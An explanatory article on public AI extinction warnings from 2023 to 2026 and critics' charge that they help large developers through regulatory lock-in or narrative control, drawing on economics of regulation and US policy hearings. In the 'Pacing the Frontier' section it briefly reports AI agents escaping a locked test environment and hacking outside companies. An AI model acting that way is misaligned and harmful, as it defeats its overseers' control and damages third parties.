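# AI extinction warnings and the charge that they serve large developers

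## What the extinction warnings say and what their critics accuse them of

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with several hundred signatures. It called on the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, critics from several political camps have argued that such warnings serve those same companies, either by building support for rules that only large firms can comply with or by steering public debate. Some people who believe the warnings reply that speakers invite this suspicion by understating the danger, and that stating it outright and demanding action to match would weaken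 the charge.

The sentence commits its signers to rather little. It gives no probability, no date and no account of how AI would kill anybody. A signer accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk deserves the kind of attention governments give to pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern.

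Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported over 350 signers on the day the statement was released. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of two younger AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Other signers, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the US congressman Ted Lieu, had no AI product to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

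The May 2023 sentence contains no *ask*, the word advocates use for the policy that a speaker requests alongside a warning, such as reporting duties, licensing, outside audits or a halt to development. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, came closest in the press release, where he spoke of putting guardrails in place and setting up institutions, but he named no rule. Leaving out an ask made the list of signatories longer, since people who favoured licensing AI companies and people who feared it could both sign. It also left each company free to add its own request later.

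### Four public statements, 2023 to 2026

Three other collective texts come up often in the dispute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found, published two of them. Employees of AI companies signed the most recent.

| Statement | Claim | Ask | Who signed | Company heads among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | AI labs are in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, through a government moratorium if necessary; new regulators, audits and liability rules | 31,810 people by August 2026, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak | Yes, of smaller AI developers: Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) and Connor Leahy (Conjecture) |
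| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war | None | Over 350 people at release, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Bill Gates | Yes: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and others |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms all humans, with dangers that run from lost jobs to possible extinction | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 71,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry | Some AI executives, including Mostaque; no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta among the signers FLI publicised |
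| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress may accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the systems | US government support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development | 1,324 employees of AI companies by early August 2026 | Yes: Dario Amodei |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though the press took it up a week later. It calls for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It presents the worst outcomes as questions, including whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and does not use the word "extinction". It also cites OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and argues that this point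 has come.

More than 1,300 people had signed the letter by 30 March, according to Fortune (2023), which listed the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture but nobody who ran a large developer. The letter targeted *large developers*, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that its request concerned only a very small pool of developers and that it wanted no ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

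On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a much stronger demand than before, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI's press officer Hardin (2026) defined superintelligence in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and national security risks. Some signers described the demand differently from the text. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the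 campaign group Ekō, while FLI's index of open letters gives 134,015.

*Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the AI industry. It appeared on 28 July 2026, one week after OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signers worry that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and that progress will then outrun human control. They asked for the means to slow down, rather than an actual slowdown, because each company and each country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and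 Meta*, 2026).

akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on its first day as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and includes 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had 1,324 entries, and Willison (2026) noted that they included Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who later started Safe Superintelligence. The signers are a small share of the companies' workforces. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) passed on an estimate of 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz does not list Altman among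 OpenAI's prominent signers, although Altman told a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Only the May 2023 sentence is strictly an *extinction-focused statement*, meaning a public statement whose main claim is that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently disempower them. The other three texts make stronger requests and softer or broader claims. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 sentence, which makes no request, and Anthropic's Amodei also signed the request for tools. None of the three is among the publicised signers of the two texts that would have stopped some development. A chief executive might avoid those two because a halt would cost the company money, or because he thinks a halt would fail unless every rival and every government joined, and a list of names can't show which.

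Some people who fear AI more than the 2026 letter's signers let on complained that the letter was too soft. Its first sentence acknowledges only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction, called this "softpedaling". His version was that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He wanted a *plain statement*, which says directly what one believes AI will or may do instead of raising a milder concern that seems easier to accept. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, since a blunter text would have had fewer signers. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic signed the July letter and also made plain statements that September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026)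 describes how Coxon resigned, publicly accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

### Lock-in and narrative control

Suspicion of the May 2023 statement began on the day of its release, when the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In at least one early online discussion, the most common objection was instead that the AI companies were attempting *regulatory capture*, the economist's term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Both suspicions are often called regulatory capture, but they describe different ways of profiting from a warning and require different evidence.

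The accusation of *regulatory lock-in* is that frightening the public and legislators about AI leads to rules that entrench today's leading firms by making it too costly for others to enter the market or compete. A company with billions in revenue can pay for licences, audits and a compliance department more easily than a start-up can, though the size of this advantage depends on the rule. Critics worry especially about *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the models. A developer cannot recall published parameters or monitor what people do with them, so a duty to control every use of a model could be manageable for a company that sells access through its own servers but impossible for one that gives the model away.

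Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, made an early version of this accusation in an essay on the day the CAIS statement appeared in May 2023. He wrote that the companies were in effect shouting "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing. According to Popular Science's summary of the essay, he thought that hype and paranoia were hiding AI's demonstrable problems while the companies tried to consolidate their hold on the industry. The summary doesn't name a law that would bring about this consolidation, and the CAIS statement requests no specific policy. A critic who argues that the statement would entrench large developers must therefore show what the same companies requested from legislators and who could have afforded to comply. The pause letter gave critics more evidence, since its signers did want auditing, certification and official tracking of large pools of computing power,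 but the heads of the large developers were not the ones requesting these measures.

*Narrative control* means shaping which AI problems people discuss, how powerful the products seem, and who counts as an expert on them, and it requires no law. Griffin (2023) set out the charge in *The real reason companies are warning*, published in the Independent a day after the statement appeared. He called the statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign" because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is powerful. He also objected to the comparison with pandemics, because a virus mutates on its own whereas a dangerous AI system results from its developers' choices. And he thought that attention to extinction distracted people from the weaknesses of existing AI and the ethical questions around it.

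Griffin's last point has become a separate argument, the *distraction claim*, which holds that talk of extinction lowers public concern about harms AI already causes. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science in May 2023 that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker listed the neglected harms as algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and the consumption of resources that worsens climate change. DAIR had published a similar objection to the pause letter in March. That month, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. His reply concerns what people ought to worry about,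 whereas the distraction claim is a prediction about what they will worry about after hearing a warning. Researchers can test that prediction by looking for a *framing effect*, a change in opinion that comes from how a speaker presents an issue.

The two accusations, lock-in and narrative control, could each be true without the other. A warning might make a company's products look powerful and draw attention away from other complaints even if no legislature passes anything. A warning might also alarm a few legislators and lead to a bill that burdens small developers, with the public barely noticing. Evidence for lock-in therefore has to come from the text of rules, the cost of complying with them and lobbying records, while evidence for narrative control has to come from what people read and how it affects their opinions.

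### Sincerity, benefit and danger

Arguments about the warnings tend to mix three separate questions. The first is whether the people who say that AI could kill everyone believe it. Private letters, early writings and personal sacrifices can help answer this, and the answer can differ between two people who signed the same statement. The second is who would benefit from any proposed rule, which a lawyer or an economist could study without knowing its supporters' motives. The third is whether AI could cause human extinction, which depends on what the systems can do and whether people can control them, regardless of what companies say about the risk.

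Griffin thought the warning was convenient for the companies that signed it, but he also wrote in the same article that "the danger is very real indeed" and that people should heed the warning. He left more or less open whether Altman or Hassabis believed what they had signed, and his argument did not depend on the answer. A reader who took only his first point might wrongly conclude that the companies had invented the danger.

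Defenders of a rule can make the opposite mistake by treating its supporters' evident conviction as proof that it serves the public. Rushkoff, who had accused the companies of bluffing, did not accept that inference. In an email to Popular Science, he condensed his view to match the brevity of the statement and wrote of the signers: "They mean well. Most of them." The economist Bruce Yandle used the term *bootleggers and Baptists* for situations in which conviction and profit favor the same side, after the sincere campaigners and illicit sellers who both gain when the law closes liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists' sincerity does not reduce the bootleggers' takings, and neither group's motives show how harmful drink is.

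## How safety rules can protect large developers from competition

Economists had explained how companies can profit from regulation decades before anyone proposed a law on AI. In the standard account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this view, an industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions in exchange for regulation. It can seek cash, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or help with fixing prices. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to make studying the rule worthwhile, while the companies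 organise because they have a great deal to gain.

Stigler's most striking example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States and had not let in a single new trunk carrier since 1938. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. For eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers, he tested whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger and more urban. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted, but he admitted that the results were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses and gives as its main example his famous line that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry.

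One of Stigler's findings complicates the accusation of lock-in against AI companies. He thought that small firms get more out of regulation than their market share would suggest, because politicians respond to political strength as well as size. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. By that reasoning, we would expect AI laws to include exemptions for small developers.

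People now call all of this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Acquiring a rule is different from capturing an agency. A company acquires a rule by shaping it before it becomes law, and the evidence is in drafts, testimony and lobbying records. It captures an agency when a regulator that legislators set up to serve the public comes to serve the industry, and the evidence is in dropped cases, lenient decisions and officials who leave for jobs at the companies they supervised.

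The classic text on regulatory capture is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture, although it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. When critics first accused AI companies of regulatory capture in 2023, the United States had no AI regulator, so they must have meant that the companies were trying to get one created that they could capture.

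Bruce Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the source of that phrase, explains why the public accepts such rules. Yandle joined a federal body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Instead, he met company representatives who feared he might succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that industry wants protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built rule can provide it while citizens see only the public purpose that campaigners supply.

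Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply equally to everyone, since these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A uniform duty on AI developers can weigh most heavily on small firms, and so can entrench large ones even if none of them lobbied for it. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It does leave a lot out, including any way to measure how much the bootleggers influenced a particular rule.

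### Why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money

A company can gain from a costly rule if its rivals lose more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go bankrupt. Raising a rival's costs is cheaper because the large firm does not have to lose money first, and safer because it gains even if the rival survives, since a rival with higher costs sells less. In their example, a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

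Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm keeps selling until the price equals its marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, and the dominant firm serves the demand that remains. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, they supply less, more customers are left for the dominant firm, and it can charge more for the same output. With its output held constant, the price rises by

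ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how sharply the small firms expand when it does. The rule pays for the dominant firm if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities equal 1, the price rises by a third of the small firms' extra cost. A rule that adds $3 a unit to their costs then lets the dominant firm charge $1 more, so the firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $1 to its own average cost. With 90 per cent of the market, it could charge only about 27 cents more, so a near-monopolist has little to gain from raising its rivals' costs.

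The formula does not fit AI safety rules perfectly. An audit or licence application is mostly a fixed cost, which a developer pays once per model or per year however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it would not raise prices in the way just described. It protects large developers by making some small firms close and deterring others from starting, which Salop and Scheffman also allowed for.

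### A $5 million rule

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, write reports and hire auditors, and that this costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.025 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 25 per cent for one with revenue of $20 million.

If legislators exempt every company with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.025 per cent of its revenue, which it will hardly notice. The burden moves to companies near the threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $500 million goes from paying nothing to paying $5 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue. If it makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales before compliance costs, it has to grow to $525 million before it earns as much as it did just below the threshold. Until then it would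 do better to stay small, split itself up or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. If it sold itself, the exemption would have created a form of lock-in. Legislators can soften the jump by phasing in the duties over a range of revenue or by giving companies a year or two to comply after they cross the threshold.

Revenue may also be the wrong measure. For a start-up with $20 million in sales, a $5 million compliance cost is 25 per cent of revenue, but it is much easier to afford if the company has $1 billion from investors. Such a start-up might also train a model as dangerous as any large developer's, and a revenue exemption could leave that model unregulated. A threshold based on the computing power or money used in a training run tracks the danger better, and it would still exempt most small firms because they can't afford runs that large. If a competitive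 model costs $1 billion to train, a $5 million rule adds half of one per cent to that cost, so the main barrier to entry is the training run itself.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Economists measured something similar after the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, analytics and other services. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

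By the end of 2018, the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both faded in the market as a whole, but the GDPR's effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR's enforcement to six months after it. They found that vendors of every size lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share in advertising and analytics.

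These studies partly support the lock-in argument. A law with a public purpose quickly helped the largest firms relative to the rest. However, neither study isolates the effect of compliance costs, and customers' choices may have mattered as much. A website owner nervous about the law could drop an obscure vendor and keep Google. A hospital buying AI software under a new safety law might reason the same way. Exempting small developers from the law would not help them there, and could even hurt them if the hospital preferred a supplier that had passed an audit. The comparison with AI is loose, since the GDPR applied to a market with many small vendors, whereas few companies can train the most capable AI models to begin with.

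### Who pays under each kind of rule

Licensing comes closest to what Stigler described, because a newcomer needs permission before it can compete. In American interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although truckers filed almost 43,000 new applications in those years. A start-up would need time as well as money to get an AI licence. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is unlicensed has nothing to sell. Drug approval shows that such a rule may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that safety rules can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Proving that a new medicine works is expensive, and established drug companies can bear that cost much better than small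 innovators can.

Reporting and audit requirements, like the $5 million example, put a fixed cost on each developer or each model, and the threshold determines who pays. Publishing a safety plan costs little. Having outsiders test every version of a model costs more, and the burden is heaviest for a company that releases many models with few customers each. Peltzman gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, whose administrative costs he says led many smaller banks to leave the market.

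Liability, which makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, is less favorable to large companies. Expected damages grow with the number of users, and a victim's lawyers will prefer a defendant with money. A start-up can go bankrupt and leave the damages unpaid. But liability can favor large companies if the law requires every developer to carry insurance, because an insurer may charge a new company with no safety record a high premium or refuse to cover it. It can also favor them if the developer of an open-weight model is liable for harm that others cause after modifying it.

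Limits on releasing open-weight models can help companies that sell access to their own models. They correspond to Stigler's curbs on substitutes, such as the suppression of margarine that butter producers wanted. A free model is a substitute for a paid one, so a ban on publishing the parameters would protect the seller's prices even if compliance cost nothing. Start-ups, universities and small businesses that build on free models would lose, and a size threshold would not help them if the rule stopped a large developer from publishing the models they use. Large developers do not share an interest in these limits, because some of them publish models themselves.

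Stigler studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had a public purpose, but railroads also wanted to hold back a competitor. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where roads were better, where more farmers owned trucks, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Together these factors explained about half the variation in the limits. The limits seem to have reflected both road conditions and railroad interests, and a limit on open-weight models could have a similarly mixed origin. Judging such a limit would then require separating the parts that reduce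 danger from those that only reduce competition, like the lower weight limit for trucks serving two or more stations.

Letting developers choose and pay their own auditors mainly harms the public. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, especially with a large developer, which has more contracts to offer. The audit rule could then cost little and only look like oversight. It could also hurt smaller competitors if auditors treat large developers' existing practices as the standard for everyone. A public body that assigned auditors and set their fees would remove much of this problem, though someone would still have to decide how much small developers pay.

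Compute caps, which limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model, restrict the largest companies first. A start-up far below the cap can ignore it and gets a chance to catch up. But a cap could still harm competition, depending on its design. If a government allotted computing power in proportion to what each company used last year, the leaders would receive most of it and could perhaps sell the surplus. If leaders could keep selling models they had trained before the cap, rivals could match those models only by finding more efficient methods. The oil quotas of 1959 suggest that allotments need not favour large companies, since politicians gave small refiners more than their proportional share.

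### Whether a halt would protect the leaders

A halt to training could help leading developers, even though it would forbid what they do best. It might keep them in the lead, or it might work like a cartel, in which competitors agree to hold back so that all of them earn more.

Whether a halt keeps the leading company ahead depends on what it forbids. If a government stopped all new training runs but let companies keep selling existing models, the company with the best model would keep its lead during the halt. Rivals could improve their apps and cut their prices, but they couldn't train anything better. A company with a stronger unreleased model would benefit even more. If the halt instead limits capability, developers below the limit can keep improving their models, and the leader's advantage shrinks. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023 was of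 this type, since OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4 while its competitors caught up. A prohibition on superintelligence also limits capability, but at a much higher level.

A government-enforced slowdown in AI training could work like a cartel for large developers. Imagine that two developers each sell $20 billion worth of AI services a year and spend $15 billion training the next model, leaving each with $5 billion, ignoring other costs. If both stop training and keep their customers, each has $20 billion. But if only one stops, the other would take all the customers and have $25 billion left after paying for training. A private agreement to stop would therefore tend to break down, and competition authorities might well prosecute it. Government enforcement would solve both problems for the companies. Salop and Scheffman showed that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally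 can raise an industry's total profits, provided that barriers keep newcomers out, customers are not very sensitive to price, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs.

The example assumes that new models only move customers from one company to another. If better models instead doubled total sales to $80 billion, two developers that kept racing would each have $25 billion after training costs, more than the $20 billion each would get from stopping. AI since 2023 seems closer to this second case, as customers have paid for things that earlier models could not do and investors have put in money expecting more. A slowdown would also have to cover foreign developers, or the leaders would lose customers to them.

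A halt could protect the leaders if it banned all new training, let old models stay on sale, applied to foreign rivals and came when the market had stopped growing. A limit that rivals could still train models up to would do little for the leaders, and a halt that also withdrew their best models from sale would cost them a great deal in lost revenue. Supporters of a slowdown who want to avoid a cartel can ask for terms like these, along with an end date or a review by people outside the companies.

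### What studies of AI policy have found

Only a few researchers have looked for regulatory capture in AI policy itself. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

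Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13. Influence through academic funding came up in 10, companies' control over information about their own systems in nine, and the media and the status of technology executives in seven each. Procedural obstruction came up in only one.

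Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. A think-tank economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A think-tank executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success, a reason that has weakened as their sales have grown. But a former congressional staffer described a smaller-scale motive for lock-in, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to reach the same level while it spends nothing more.

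The interviews show what a small group of informed people believed in early 2024, before any general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they asked only about harmful influence. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues also doubted that some accusations of capture were sincere, because the companies and investors who make them often stand to gain if the rule is defeated.

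In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map the methods of capture from news reports. They listed 27 methods, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, then discussed any differences until they agreed. The team counted 249 instances of the listed methods.

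The figure is less exact than it sounds. Before the discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same methods in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had not agreed on any. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-collected articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The list of methods includes ignoring existing law, which is misconduct but hardly a way to obtain a rule. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture there is or whether any of these methods changed a policy.

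The researchers found arguments accompanying industry influence in 49 articles and sorted them into eleven groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it amounts to red tape, in 15. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness. None of the eleven groups consists of warnings about extinction or catastrophe. A different sample might have included some, particularly one covering the spring of 2023, which this one does not. But the two studies used different methods and both mostly found an industry that wanted less regulation, which makes a general campaign for heavy rules unlikely. A particular company may still have tried to shape a particular rule against its rivals, and checking that requires looking at the bills.

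### What it would take to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss reject the common inference that whoever benefits from a rule must have arranged it. They compare it to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him argue with his father a few days before the father's death. The argument makes him a suspect, but the police still need evidence. Their academic examples include two economists who found that workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones and called this "predation". Another scholar noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust, and concluded that the firms valued it as a barrier to newcomers. But the rule could also have stayed in place because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of passing any law in Washington.

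Carpenter and Moss ask much more of anyone alleging capture, who must say what policy would have served the public interest, show that the actual policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused a good part of the shift. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. They think Stigler's favourite example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest, though even there the evidence is weaker than most people think.

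Applied to the invented $5 million law, the standard would require more evidence than the figure of 25 per cent. It would require an early draft that exempted small companies, a later draft that did not, records of a large developer lobbying for the change in between, and a reason to think that the exemption would not have let dangerous models through. Without that last item, the large developer might have been right to oppose the exemption. Similarly, someone who says that companies captured a law by weakening it has to show that the stronger version would have served the public better.

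In their conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could be but still worth having. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If a large developer had talked legislators out of exempting small companies from the $5 million law, and the law still prevented more harm than it caused, that would be weak capture. The sensible response would be to add the exemption and keep the law.

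## What developers asked for in each fight over AI rules

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license developers of powerful AI. The statement included no such request. Since then the large developers have had to take positions on proposed rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, and those positions are a better test of the lock-in charge than the wording of any warning.

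### 2023: a licence in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also wanted outside experts to audit each model against the agency's standards.

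Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold should trigger a licensing requirement. Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He didn't think that existing models needed a licence. He wanted to leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and said that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". He told the senators that one danger of regulation was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

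Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured licensing, replied that regulatory capture was another danger, since rules might only "keep out the little players". Senator Cory Booker had already asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Altman expected only a few companies to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in that but also benefits, because officials would have fewer developers to watch.

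The licence Altman described would have exempted most start-ups, but a company catching up with OpenAI would have needed one at about the time it became a serious competitor. He didn't specify a fee, a waiting time or a numerical threshold, so nobody can calculate how much protection OpenAI would have gained. Congress never created the licensing agency.

The best-known accusations came in the following months. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists for an essay on AI. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his view that the Baptists are "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", who end up with regulatory capture and a cartel. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised his alternative as letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, with no barriers to open-source models. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z),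 has since made the argument part of its politics, saying it built its political programme so that new companies could compete without established ones shutting them out.

Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research group Google Brain, objected to licensing in particular. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes him calling it a "massively, colossally dumb idea". In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he argued that large companies were spreading fear to get licensing or heavy reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had the most to gain. He granted that some people who promote such fears are sincere.

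Ng wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the size of models. He compared limits on large AI models to limits on powerful electric motors. Either a strong or a weak motor can go into a weapon or a faulty medical device, so he wanted rules for the device. He also wanted duties to grow with the number of users, because a service with 100 million users can do more harm than one with 100 and can afford more compliance work. Ng and Altman both wanted lighter rules for small companies, but Altman thought the danger came from a model's abilities, while Ng thought it came from the model's use.

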